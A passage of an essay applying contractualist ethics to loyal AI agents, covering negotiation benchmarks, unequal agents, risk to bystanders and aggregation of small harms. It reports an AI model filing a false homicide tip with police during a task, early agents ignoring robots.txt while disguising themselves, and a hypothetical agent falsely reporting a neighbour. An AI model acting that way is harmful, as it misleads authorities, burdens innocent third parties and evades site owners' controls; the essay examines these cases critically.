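*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an early result on larger sums. Nine language models bargained over 50 real products from a collection of electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five buyer budgets and at most 30 rounds of haggling. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost.

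To measure what a mismatch costs, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. They compared 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal. Weak sellers facing a strong buyer took in 9.5% less on average than a strong seller would have, and 14% less in the worst pairing. Weak buyers facing a strong seller paid roughly 2% more, which came to nearly $30,000 because the average price in these cases was over $1.4 million.

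The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's did. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. Against a GPT-3.5 buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. Consumers are mostly buyers, so if this holds outside the experiment, a better agent may not protect them much from a shop with an excellent one. I expect some of the gap comes from the set-up, though, since only the seller's agent knew what the product had cost.

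A weak agent can also hurt its own user through its own mistakes. The smaller of the two Qwen models exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 3% for DeepSeek's models and the newer GPT models. No model did this when the budget matched or exceeded the retail price, so only buyers with smaller budgets faced this risk. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone and whose agent bought one for $900. Buyers with large budgets had a milder problem, because their agents tended to accept the first price within budget and got smaller discounts than agents with less to spend.

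These simulations used old models and very simple instructions, and newer work only partly confirms their results. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business for a year and bargain with its suppliers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, captured 81% of the available bargaining range, compared with 60% for the weakest, Kimi K2.6. Results varied about four times as much between models as between types of supplier.

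Other recent results suggest that a stronger model does not always beat a weaker one. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a clear link between size and performance only among Google's Gemini models. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a more capable buyer model did not necessarily get more for the buyer, and greater capability tended to produce more even splits. Such splits help the counterparty more than the person who paid for the model.

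Together, the experiments give fairly strong evidence that it matters which agent a person has, and much weaker evidence that the biggest or most expensive one always wins. They also vary only one part of the problem. *Agentic Inequality* defines its subject as the differences in power and outcomes that arise from differences in the availability, quality and quantity of agents. Quality includes intelligence, speed, reliability, temperament and access to other software. Quantity matters because someone with fifty agents can follow fifty leads at once, although extra agents add less if they are all alike.

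The same paper argues that agents differ from earlier unequal technologies because they act as delegates and compete with each other directly. For example, a neighbour's agent can bid against you for a flat, whereas a neighbour's faster computer might only have made you envious.

### The flats again

Suppose the landlord of the 100 flats ignores need and gives each household a chance in proportion to the weight of its application, which depends on the household's agent. If all 1,000 households have equally good agents, each still has a 10% chance of getting a flat, and the agents have changed only the resources needed to compete.

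That cost can grow without limit. Suppose a household can pay $20 to upgrade to an agent that triples the weight of its application. A household that upgrades alone raises its chance from 10% to about 30%. If everyone else upgrades and it doesn't, its chance falls to about 3%. So every household has a reason to pay, but once all thousand have paid, each is back at 10% and together they have spent $20,000 competing for the same 100 flats. Every household can object to this, because each would be better off under a rule that made the upgrade pointless. *Virtual Agent Economies* considers auctions as a fair way to divide resources among agents. A plain lottery would also end the race, but neither would favour the family in the shelter without some adjustment for need.

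Now suppose only 200 households have the stronger agents. Their applications carry 3 units of weight each and the other 800 carry 1 each, which makes 1,400 units for 100 flats. A household with a strong agent has a chance of 300/1,400, or about 21%, and everyone else has a chance of 100/1,400, or about 7%. The 200 can expect about 43 flats between them instead of 20, which leaves about 57 for the other 800 instead of 80.

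A household can therefore have two different complaints. It can object to unrestricted loyalty if rival agents hold on to spare offers or search its court records, even if all the agents are equal. If its chance falls from 10% to 7% because 200 others have better agents, it can object to the inequality.

But a defender of loyal agents can't dismiss the second complaint as somebody else's problem, because unequal agents threaten rivals by taking sides. If all agents were impartial, a more capable one would not give its own household an advantage, and differences in quality would do other people little harm. The case for loyalty in Scanlon's terms relied on everyone having a competent agent, and it weakens as the gap between agents grows.

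### Bystanders and people without agents

Bystanders' complaints are often more about automation than loyalty. Pattison and colleagues say platforms have told them that an agent answering one user's question may generate 20 times as much web traffic as a person would, although scrapers collecting training data still account for most of the automated load. An impartial agent that searched as widely would slow a website down just as much. Loyalty probably adds to the problem, because an agent that counts only its principal's interests has no reason to stop when the next search helps its principal slightly but burdens everyone else more.

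Other side effects are harder to measure. An agent that reads its principal's email also reads what friends and relatives wrote in confidence. Pattison and colleagues want websites to admit agents in most cases, but they accept third parties' privacy as a legitimate reason to restrict agents. They also accept that some places, such as online support groups, may need to keep agents out.

In legal disputes, AI help for one side can burden everyone else. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports lawyers' complaints that clients who consult AI arrive with unrealistic expectations and irrelevant or inaccurate case law, which makes cases harder to settle. The opponent has to keep fighting a case that might have ended, and people waiting for a court date may wait longer. These clients use AI as an adviser, not as an agent that acts for them, and the lawyers are not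 neutral about clients who second-guess them. Still, an agent that could file papers by itself might well make the problem worse.

People with no agent include those who can't afford one, those whose language the agents handle badly, and those who don't want one. They face capable opponents. *PieArena* (2026), which draws on 167 negotiations between people at an elite business school, found that leading models already negotiated at the level of MBA students. Most people who want a cheaper phone contract lack an MBA student's training and have limited time to negotiate.

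They may also lose the protection of posted prices. A shop that posts one price charges shy and stubborn customers the same. In the experiments in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the most successful seller agents opened far above cost and came down gradually, so buyers paid different prices depending on how well they resisted. Deals still closed at nearly the highest possible rate. Buyers who gave way quickly paid more than they had to, and a tired person with no agent is likely to do the same. If shops replaced price tags with negotiating agents, people who never asked for the change would have to haggle over a kettle or pay extra.

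Being excluded for lack of an agent is worse than getting a bad price. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become agent-only where agents outcompete people on speed or cost. *Agentic Inequality* warns that citizens without agents could be disadvantaged if governments design public services around them. Suppose the landlord accepts applications only from agents, and 50 of the 1,000 households have none. Their chance of being accepted drops from 10% to zero, while each of the other 950 gains about half a percentage point. The 50 have a far stronger complaint against this rule than anyone could raise against keeping a paper form. This is true even of those who could have had an agent but refused one because they didn't want software reading their post.

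### Worse off than what?

A household that says loyal agents have made it worse off must be comparing its position with something. The table shows how the chance of getting a flat changes for an ordinary household, one with no consultant, no special treatment and no stronger agent, depending on what the city had before. The figures in the first column are invented for illustration.

| Baseline | Chance at the baseline | Change with equal agents | Change if 200 others have stronger agents |
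|---|---|---|---|
| No agents: everyone fills in their own forms | 10.0% | None | Down 2.9 points |
| Paid human advocates: 50 households hire consultants who triple the weight of an application | 9.1% | Up 0.9 points | Down 1.9 points |
| Platform-run agents: a listings site doubles the weight of 400 households that pay for promotion | 7.1% | Up 2.9 points | None |

Compared with a world without agents, equal agents give the ordinary household only the burden of competing, and unequal agents leave it clearly worse off. Equal agents are an improvement over paid advocates. Compared with platform-run agents, even unequal agents leave the household no worse off, so it no longer seems to have a complaint.

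I don't think what the city had before defeats the household's objection. Equal agents are still an alternative, so the household can object that it has a 7% chance when another feasible rule would give it 10%. Pattison and colleagues similarly argue that, with agents that filter what people see online, the choice is between different systems for directing attention, with no "neutral status quo" to return to. That argument helps the case for agents, but it also means that nobody can excuse a bad arrangement of agents just by pointing to a worse platform.

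Measuring complaints against the past has an even odder result. The 50 households that hired consultants each had a 27% chance, and equal agents would cut it to 10%. Nobody else in the table loses as much. If the strongest complaint belonged to whoever lost most, these households could block a rule that helped the other 950, only because they could once buy a better place in the queue.

Ignoring the past doesn't fully remove the difficulty. If we compare equal agents directly with the arrangement in which 200 households have stronger ones, each of the 200 gains about 11 percentage points from the inequality, and each of the 800 loses only about 3. If the strength of an objection depended only on the number of points at stake, each of the 200 would have a stronger objection to equality than any of the 800 would have to inequality. Adding up the points wouldn't settle the matter either, because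 the 200 gain about 23 flats in total and the 800 lose the same number.

A contractualist has to say that something besides the size of the change matters, and I think there are two good candidates. First, someone with a 7% chance has less than someone with a 21% chance, and so has a stronger claim to the next improvement. Second, a household that drops to 7% because it couldn't afford a better subscription can object to the reason for the drop as well as to the number, much as Scanlon allows people to object to how a principle assigns its burdens. Neither consideration comes with an exact weight relative to the size of the change, and people who weigh them differently will tolerate different gaps between agents.

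### The case that cheap agents help

Defenders of universal agents can fairly object that people who worry about weaker agents overlook how unequal advocacy already is. *Agentic Inequality* asks whether gaps between agents deserve stricter standards than the gaps in legal and financial advice that societies already tolerate, and leaves the question open. If a $20 subscription replaces most of what a $400-an-hour negotiator does, the person who could never afford the negotiator gains most, even if someone richer has a $200 subscription.

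The experiments give this argument some support. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a buyer who accepted every opening quote would have kept 50% of the bargaining range, while even the weakest of the 18 models kept 60%. So a person with a poor agent may do worse than a person with a good one but still better than they would have done alone, particularly if they usually take the first offer. However, the suppliers were simulated. Real sellers who know that every buyer now haggles can raise their opening prices, which would erase some of the gain.

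Agents could also save people a lot of effort. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect them to dramatically reduce transaction costs, the time and trouble of searching, negotiating and completing a purchase. This would allow some deals that would otherwise never happen and that benefit both sides. Anthropic's office market probably contained many of these, since few people would have spent an evening trying to sell 19 ping-pong balls. 46% of that market's participants said they would pay for such a service.

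The gaps between agents may also be smaller than the gaps between human advocates. A brilliant lawyer can take only so many clients, whereas a company can run the same model for a millionaire and a cleaner. If the cheaper version is good enough for most tasks, paying more will buy little. The scarcity that partly excuses unequal access to lawyers is weaker for agents, which is encouraging but also makes a large gap harder to justify. *Agentic Inequality* predicts broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses, because companies have a strong incentive to charge more for better planning, greater reliability and larger numbers of agents.

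How much cheap agents help therefore depends largely on what people use them for. An agent that finds its principal an unclaimed tax credit, or gets a wrongful parking fine cancelled, usually takes nothing from the neighbours. In such cases a weak agent is much better than none, and a neighbour's stronger agent does no harm. But when 1,000 households compete for 100 flats, a weak agent may be worth having only because everyone else has one. The complaint against unequal agents and the case for guaranteeing everyone an agent of a minimum standard are both strongest in contests like this.

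## Rare harms: judging by prospects or by victims

When 200 households have stronger agents, the other 800 each have a slightly lower chance of getting a flat, and their complaints are much the same. Other harms fall on very few people. An agent's mistake might make one stranger in a million lose their job and home, and harm no one else. A contractualist then has to decide whether to judge the complaint by the tiny risk that everyone ran or by what happened to the stranger.

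### A false tip to the police

An AI model has already made trouble for outsiders in this way. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026).

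Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), more than eleven weeks after the event. The tip had ended up as spam and probably did little harm, but the police called the delay unacceptable. The headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) quotes the police's reminder that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

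Claude was not acting for a user, so excessive loyalty didn't cause this. But the people it could have hurt were in the same position as outsiders to a loyal agent. A detective might have wasted a week on the tip, the victim's relatives might have had false hope, and an innocent person might have come under suspicion if the tip had named one. None of them knew about the test or had anything to gain from it. A loyal agent could do something similar on purpose, for example by reporting its principal's neighbour to the police on thin evidence to win a dispute over a fence.

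### Ten victims in ten million

Suppose everyone in a country of 10 million people has an agent, and the country lets these agents send reports and complaints to public bodies without a person checking each one. This saves each person about $20 worth of time and trouble a year. Each year, everyone also faces a one-in-a-million chance that somebody's agent will wrongly report them and they will lose their job and home before anyone corrects the mistake. We'll value that loss at $500,000. These figures are invented. We should expect ten victims a year, and if the mistakes are independent, the chance of a year with no victims is about 1 in 22,000.

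The philosopher Aaron James describes the resulting dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If we judge by outcomes, a person who has lost their home has a far stronger complaint than someone who has lost $20, so they can reject the permission. But the same reasoning seems to forbid flying, building bridges and most other useful activities, since nearly all of them eventually ruin or kill someone. If we judge only by prospects, each person's expected loss is 50 cents a year (a millionth of $500,000). The permission would then be acceptable even if it saved each person only 60 cents, although ten people would still lose their homes.

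Ex post contractualism bases objections on outcomes, so anyone who will foreseeably suffer a harm has an objection that reflects the harm's full size, even if nobody can yet identify that person. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, notes that "ex post" refers to the outcome we expect, not the one that occurs, so we can apply the test before making a decision. He treats a harm as foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it.

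Under ex ante contractualism, the strength of a person's objection depends on their prospects. We multiply each burden they might bear by its probability, given what we know when we decide, and add up the results. On either view, we then compare objections one person at a time, as in Scanlon's original test.

In 1998 Scanlon favoured the ex post view, partly because some rules look good to everyone in advance but turn out terribly for a few people. One such rule would pick a small number of people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. Almost everyone could expect to gain from the discoveries, so it is hard to see who could object on the ex ante view. Scanlon later moved to the ex ante view, crediting an early version of a paper by Johann Frick.

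### Frick's vaccines

That paper is Frick (2015), *Contractualism and social risk*. Its main example concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine, and there is time to produce only one kind. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the choices before criticising Frick's conclusions:

- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
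- The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the other children.
- The selective vaccine saves 999,000 children unharmed but is useless for 1,000 children whose names we know, because of their genes.

Rüger scores a life in full health at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The paralysing vaccine gives each child a score of 8. The risky vaccine gives each child an expected score of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. The selective vaccine gives most children a score of 10 and the 1,000 named children a score of 0.

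On the ex post view, we have to choose the paralysing vaccine. About 1,000 children will die if we choose the risky one, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child who walks on crutches. For the same reason, the ex post view also implies that there is little difference between the risky vaccine and the selective one. Frick thinks the difference is large, because with the risky vaccine we know that someone will die, but with the selective vaccine "there is someone whom we know will die".

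Frick's main argument starts with a single child. If Ann were the only patient and we cared only about her interests, we would give her the risky vaccine, because 9.99 is better than 8. The same is true of every other child. Whatever happens later, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child, which we couldn't say if we had chosen the paralysing vaccine. Frick also finds it odd that a child who dies should have a stronger complaint than Ann would have had as the only patient, just because some other child would probably have died instead.

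The argument applies equally well to the permission to send reports without checking them. An adviser to any one of the 10 million citizens would say to accept it, because the citizen would gain $20 and bear a risk worth 50 cents.

James, quoted by Endörfer, defends the ex ante view with the more ordinary case of ambulances, which are allowed to break traffic rules although this raises everyone's risk of dying in a collision. We accept this because each of us has a good chance of needing an ambulance one day. James also notes that the risk of killing someone on a single trip to the shops may be too small for a driver to consider, while a regulator who can see thousands of such trips may have to act on it. Likewise, a company that handles a billion requests for agents to send complaints can't ignore a minute risk to strangers from each one, even if the user making a single request reasonably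 can.

### Does it matter whether we know who the victims are?

Rüger thinks contractualists should resist Frick's argument, even though it looks attractive. In his version of the selective vaccine case, doctors have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 whom the vaccine can't help, but a computer failure has destroyed their names. The same children will die as before. Yet as far as anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed, so Frick's view permits the vaccine it previously ruled out. If somebody restored the database, the view would forbid the vaccine again.

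In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of very thick glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the thick ones, which will leave 25 people with minor but permanent scars from the flying glass. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. Rüger scores a life with the scars at 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her, since nobody else stands to lose nearly as much.

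Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If the villain shoots at the thick boxes, each hostage has an expected score of 9.52. If he shoots at the ordinary box, each has an expected score of 9.62, because each has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed. The ex ante view implies that you should let the person in the ordinary box die.

The number of hostages determines this result. With 20 thick boxes, the two options would tie, and with fewer, the ex ante view would favor saving the person in the ordinary box. The number doesn't change how much that person loses, or how much each person with scars loses. Rüger concludes that the ex ante view lets many minor injuries outweigh a death, which contractualism was supposed to prevent. The permission for agents has the same feature. If there are ten victims, it has to save each person more than 50 cents to be acceptable in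 a population of 10 million, but only more than 5 cents in a population of 100 million.

Frick argues for giving priority to people we can identify. A miner called Jones is trapped underground, and the money needed to rescue him could instead cut the risk of death for 100 future miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because he faces certain death while each future miner would gain at most a two-point reduction in risk. Rüger replies that this shows only that Jones has the strongest claim, and that it can't explain why we should save Zeta when we can see her but let her die when we can't, because all the hostages in the opaque boxes have equal claims.

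Frick thinks his own view goes too far if there are 1,000 future miners and rescuing Jones would lead to about 20 deaths. In that case, he would also count the general loss of life. Rüger finds this too convenient, because defenders of the ex post view could also appeal to general well-being whenever their theory had an unwelcome implication.

Companies could often find out whom their agents will harm. Frick allows us to give a vaccine without finding out whom it will fail, but only if the test would be unreasonably expensive. Suppose an agent's mistakes mostly affect people who share a name and a birthday with someone who has a criminal record. Its developer could probably discover this by searching the agent's logs, which would cost very little compared with testing a million children. A developer that didn't look couldn't use Frick's argument to defend the harm to those people.

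Frick also replies to the problem of the medical experiments, as Suikkanen (2019) describes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. If a rule works through several stages of deliberate action, people must be able to justify each stage to everyone at the time they carry it out. The experiments fail this test because the unwilling patient has an overwhelming objection when the doctor picks up the scalpel. Applied to agents, the test rules out much of what unrestricted loyalty allows. For example, an agent about to report a particular neighbour on evidence it has reason to doubt can't justify the report by saying that the neighbour gained on average from a world with agents.

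### Views between the two

Suikkanen tries to keep the victims' complaints without forbidding everything useful. His view, which he calls risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism, lets people object both to what happened to them and to the risks they had to live with. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can object to the danger even if the gun doesn't fire, and also to being shot if it does.

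A child given the paralysing vaccine can object both to the paralysed leg and to having lived under a rule that was certain to cause it. A child who dies from the risky vaccine can object to dying, but lived with only a small risk of it. Suikkanen argues that if objections to risk are strong enough, the paralysed child has the stronger objection overall, and we should choose the risky vaccine after all.

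He doesn't say how strong they have to be, but Rüger's scores allow a rough estimate. A risk's size here is the harm multiplied by its probability. A paralysed child lost 2 points and lived with a risk worth 2 points, while a child who died lost 10 points and lived with a risk worth 0.01. The risky vaccine is favoured only if a point of risk counts about four times as much as a point of actual loss.

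That weight changes almost nothing in the case of agents. Even if risk counted five times as much as actual loss, each person would have to gain about $83,000 from the permission to outweigh one victim's loss of $500,000. To justify the permission when each person gains $20, risk would have to count more than 25,000 times as much, and what actually happened to people would hardly matter. Suikkanen believes that some version of his view can also permit activities such as aviation. But on this simple measure of risk, the view is nearly as strict as the ordinary ex post one when the harm is very rare and the benefit small.

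Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, instead separates two meanings of probability. Epistemic probability measures how confident we are, given what we know. Objective probability, or chance, is a feature of the world and would remain even if we knew everything. Steuwer thinks only objective chance should reduce a complaint.

He develops the view through imaginary disasters borrowed from Michael Otsuka. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is approaching, and one way to stop it would make a Florida man, Bob Johnson, lose a leg. The alternative would release dust over 40 million Californians and kill exactly one of them, who has a rare genetic condition, but nobody knows who that is. On Frick's view, each Californian can object only to a 1 in 40 million risk of death, which is trivial beside Bob's certain loss of a leg, so we should release the dust. Steuwer's view protects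 the Californian, because a particular person already has the condition and would certainly die from the dust.

Steuwer then replaces the dust with a giant roulette wheel that will kill one Californian truly at random. Before it spins, nobody is doomed, so each person can object only to a tiny chance of death. Steuwer would therefore spin the wheel rather than take Bob's leg. Otsuka would still take the leg, because one Californian is as certain to die as in the dust case.

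For agents, the answer depends on what determines who the ten victims are. If a fault affects people with certain names, existing facts may already determine who most of the victims will be, even if no one has worked it out. Those people have something close to a full complaint. If the victims are whichever strangers happen to cross an agent's path next year, Steuwer's view may allow the permission. His view is stricter about agents than it might first appear, because many software failures seem closer to the dust than to the roulette wheel. The software and the records it misreads both exist before anyone gets hurt.

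Ex post contractualists also need to say how complaints count when the number of victims is uncertain. Some would count a victim's full complaint only if a victim is guaranteed. Steuwer objects that this lets very unlikely events matter too much. If a coin toss decides which of two people is harmed, the remote chance that the coin lands on its edge and harms neither shouldn't change the verdict. He suggests ranking people by how badly they fare and discounting each rank's complaint by the chance that nobody in that rank suffers harm. For the permission, the worst-off person's complaint would then count at 99.995% of full strength, and the tenth worst-off person's at about 54%.

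These sums assume that mistakes are independent, which may be wrong for agents because millions of them can run on the same model. Imagine a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of ruining all 10 million people at once. Each person's prospects are the same as before, so the ex ante view gives the same verdict. The ex post view may become more lenient, because there will almost certainly be no victims. Many people would find this shared fault more frightening than independent mistakes, and neither view readily explains why. Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, argues that the ex ante view goes wrong when people's fates depend on one another.

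Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Rüger's 2025 survey, *Contractualism and Risk*, presents the ex ante and ex post views as the two main opposing approaches, with serious objections to each.

### When the risk falls on people without agents

So far, the people at risk have also been the people who benefit. Suppose instead that 9 million people have agents and 1 million don't, and that only those without agents are at risk. This might be because an agent quickly spots a false report about its own principal and gets it withdrawn. There are still ten victims a year. Each person without an agent now has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruin each year, which is equivalent to losing $5 a year, and gets nothing in return.

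The ex ante view still allows the permission, but the argument for it is weaker. Nobody can tell an outsider, as Frick would tell Ann's family, that this was the best choice for them. The argument now rests only on a comparison between individuals, in which a user would lose $20 from a ban and an outsider loses $5 from the permission. The saving therefore has to exceed $5, rather than the 50 cents that was enough when everyone shared the risk.

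Instead of a ban, a rule could require agents to ask their users to confirm any report that names a person. Suppose this would prevent nearly all the mistakes but take up time worth $2 a year to each user. When everyone has an agent and shares the risk, the rule isn't worth having, since each person would lose $2 to avoid a risk worth 50 cents. When the risk falls on outsiders, each of them bears a risk worth $5, which is more than the $2 the rule would cost a user. They can therefore reject the permission even on the ex ante view, and the confirmation rule becomes a duty under bounded loyalty.

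Christopher Morgan-Knapp's *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (2015) proposes a stricter ex ante standard, under which regulators would permit a useful but risky activity only if no one can expect to be worse off because of it. They could do this through safety rules, or by passing some of the benefits to those who would otherwise lose. Here, users would have to give each outsider at least $5 a year, which would cost each user about 56 cents.

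The table gives each view's verdict on the permission without confirmation or compensation, assuming that the only alternative is a ban.

| View | Everyone has an agent and shares the risk | Only the 1 million people without agents are at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Allowed: each person gains $20 for a risk worth 50 cents | Allowed, but only because a user's $20 exceeds an outsider's $5 |
| No one may expect to lose | Allowed | Rejected |
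| Objective chance | Allowed if chance picks the victims, rejected if existing facts have already settled who they are | The same, but by a smaller margin where chance picks them |
| Risk-acknowledging ex post | Rejected, unless risk counts over 25,000 times as much as actual loss | Rejected, unless risk counts over 33,000 times as much |
| Ex post | Rejected: one person loses $500,000 | Rejected for the same reason |

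The ex post view treats the two situations alike because a victim loses as much in one as in the other. It seems to overlook whether the victim had benefited from the practice. Someone who lost their home through a practice that had benefited them for years has a serious complaint, but someone who lost theirs without ever benefiting has a stronger one.

### What users would owe the victims

Compensation could make the permission much easier to justify. Endörfer discusses a case with almost the same numbers, in which ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of injury from falling aircraft parts. One of them, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses an arm. On the ex post view, flying is acceptable if people like Jeb receive enough money to make up for their injuries. The largest remaining burden would then be the loss to travellers from a ban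 on flying.

Endörfer objects that the ex ante view can't explain why Jeb should get that money. He compares a scheme that pays $500,000 to each injured person with one that pays 50 cents to everyone at risk and nothing more to the injured. In advance, both are worth 50 cents to each person. If the second scheme paid $1, anyone who cared only about expected value would prefer it, and we would then owe an injured farmer nothing beyond the dollar he had already received, which Endörfer calls callous.

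One reply Endörfer considers is that we have a duty to help badly injured people, whatever the terms of the compensation scheme. If that duty only requires driving Jeb to hospital, the result is still callous. If it also covers his losses, the ex post view can rely on it too and no longer forbids flying, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage. Another reply is that most people dislike risk and would rather have insurance. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger payment in advance would persuade them to take it instead, and that the extra cost to each person who pays would be small.

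This answer seems too quick. If cautious people would be equally happy with insurance or the larger payment, they have no objection to insurance, while the people who pay have at least a small objection to paying more. Insurance would therefore win on the ex ante view as well. But Endörfer is right that this reasoning makes Jeb's compensation depend on how people at risk feel about gambling, when it ought to depend mainly on his having lost an arm.

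In the case of agents, an insurance fund looks like a good bargain. Paying ten victims $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or about 56 cents for each of the 9 million users, who each gain $20. Paying every outsider $5 in advance would cost the same, but the fund gets the money to the people who need it. If $500,000 made up for the loss, the ex post view would accept the permission, and so would the ex ante view, since no outsider could expect to be worse off.

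Users should probably pay for the fund through the companies that supply their agents, with each company's contribution depending on how often its agents harm strangers. A flat charge on users would compensate victims just as well but give companies little reason to make fewer mistakes. Companies that pay into the fund would still have to take precautions, including the confirmation step. Endörfer reports that the philosopher Rahul Kumar would permit flying only with both proper care and a right to compensation, and Yunmeng Cai adds that people can reject a risk if a safer method would bring similar benefits.

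Some conduct remains wrong even if the victims receive compensation. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people point a six-chambered gun with five bullets at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once and pay for any injury. On both views, the stranger can reject the rule because of how it treats them, regardless of the medical bills. Similarly, a fund can cover agents' honest mistakes, but paying a fee can't give users a right to have their agents lie about other people.

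Money also can't compensate someone who has died. A false report of an armed man could bring armed police to an innocent person's door. Endörfer thinks that when a practice is almost certain to kill someone, and nobody would suffer a comparable harm without it, we should stop the practice, even if doing so is demanding. On that view, agents shouldn't report violent crimes without human confirmation, unless the reports would save at least as many lives as they take. The ex ante view would permit more, but outsiders could still insist on a check that burdens users less than the risk burdens outsiders.

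A fund can't pay victims until it finds them. In Philadelphia, the police learned where the false tip came from only because Anthropic told them, more than eleven weeks later. Someone who loses a job because an agent sent a false report to their employer might never learn what happened. Companies would therefore have to keep records of their agents' reports, look for mistakes and tell the people affected. Kapoor and colleagues want credentials that trace an agent's actions to someone accountable, which would help. Victims could still claim more easily from a fund than from a single user or company, because they would have to show that an agent had harmed them but not whose agent it was.

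## Small harms from millions of agents

Loyal agents will probably do strangers far more trivial harm than ruinous harm. Each extra search, application or appeal takes a little of other people's time, and agents can make millions of them. A compensation fund can help someone who has lost a home, but nobody would claim on it because a website took a second longer to load. Whether these small harms can amount to a serious objection depends on aggregation, which means adding up different people's smaller complaints so that together they outweigh one larger complaint. Scanlon developed his theory partly to avoid aggregation. *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* (van Gils, 2019) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought the theory's success depends on how it treats aggregation.

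### One man and a World Cup audience

Scanlon's main example is a man called Jones, who is trapped in a television station's transmitter room. Some equipment has come down on his arm, crushing his hand, and it keeps giving him agonising electric shocks. To rescue him, we would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that won't finish for another hour. His injury won't get any worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him now, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million. (Van Gils passes on the remark that with an hour to go it ought to be half-time, so nobody need miss anything. We have to assume that play is under way.)

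Utilitarians judge acts by the total well-being they produce. If waiting is ten million times as bad for Jones as missing fifteen minutes of football is for a viewer, they have to leave him there when more than ten million people are watching. Scanlon replies that each viewer can complain only about missing that football, and that no one suffers the total. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit calls this ban on aggregation the Individualist Restriction.

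Scanlon's ban on adding up small benefits across people protects outsiders from other people's agents. Suppose agents could pool what they know about addresses, which would save each of 10 million users a minute a year on deliveries. The pool would also show a violent man where his former wife now lives. The companies that make the agents know this, so they would be accepting a known harm rather than a risk. The time saved comes to about 19 years, and a company that added it up might decide that it outweighed one woman's safety. On Scanlon's view, each user can complain only about losing a minute a year, so another 100 million users would not strengthen the case for the pool.

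### A second each

The ban looks much worse when the harm to each person is tiny. Suppose an agent looking for a cheaper train ticket sends an extra request that saves its principal ten minutes but delays each of a million other people by one second. The total delay is a million seconds, or 11.6 days, which is almost 1,700 times what the principal gains. Yet nobody has a complaint larger than one second, and the principal would lose ten minutes if the agent didn't send the request, so the request passes when judged as a single act.

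Now suppose all million people have agents, and each agent sends one such request a year. Everyone gains ten minutes and loses 11.6 days. A general principle that permits these requests therefore fails. Any one person can reject it on their own behalf, because the seconds they lose add up within a single life. Scanlon calls this intrapersonal aggregation and allows it, as in the case of the ten-cent acts of pollution.

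A request passes as a single act if it saves its principal more than a second, but as a general practice it is worth having only if it saves more than 11.6 days. Most of what people would ask an agent to do falls between these two thresholds.

Because one act of this kind does almost no harm, Scanlon now thinks it is wrong mainly when it breaks an established norm that protects people from the combined harm of many such acts. Under his Principle of Established Practices, it is wrong to break a widely accepted practice that prevents something everyone has strong reason to avoid, unless the practice is unfair or needlessly burdensome.

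The web already has a practice of this sort in robots.txt, a file that website owners use to state their preferences about automated visitors. Compliance is voluntary. Pattison and colleagues report that most scrapers still comply, but some early AI agents ignored the file and disguised themselves. On Scanlon's principle, such behavior could be wrong even if no single visit slowed anything down. The makers of such agents would have to reply that the restrictions were unfair, and Pattison and colleagues do think many websites now restrict agents too much.

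"What if everybody did that?" isn't always a good objection. Scanlon gives the example of driving through Harvard Square at 5 a.m. every Wednesday. If everyone did so, there would be a traffic jam, but a principle that lets people drive there when it suits them is harmless because different times suit different people. Agents' choices may vary less. If millions of copies of one model work out the best moment to look for cancelled medical appointments, they may all pick the same one, and a principle that was harmless among people could then cause congestion.

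### How much traffic agents cause

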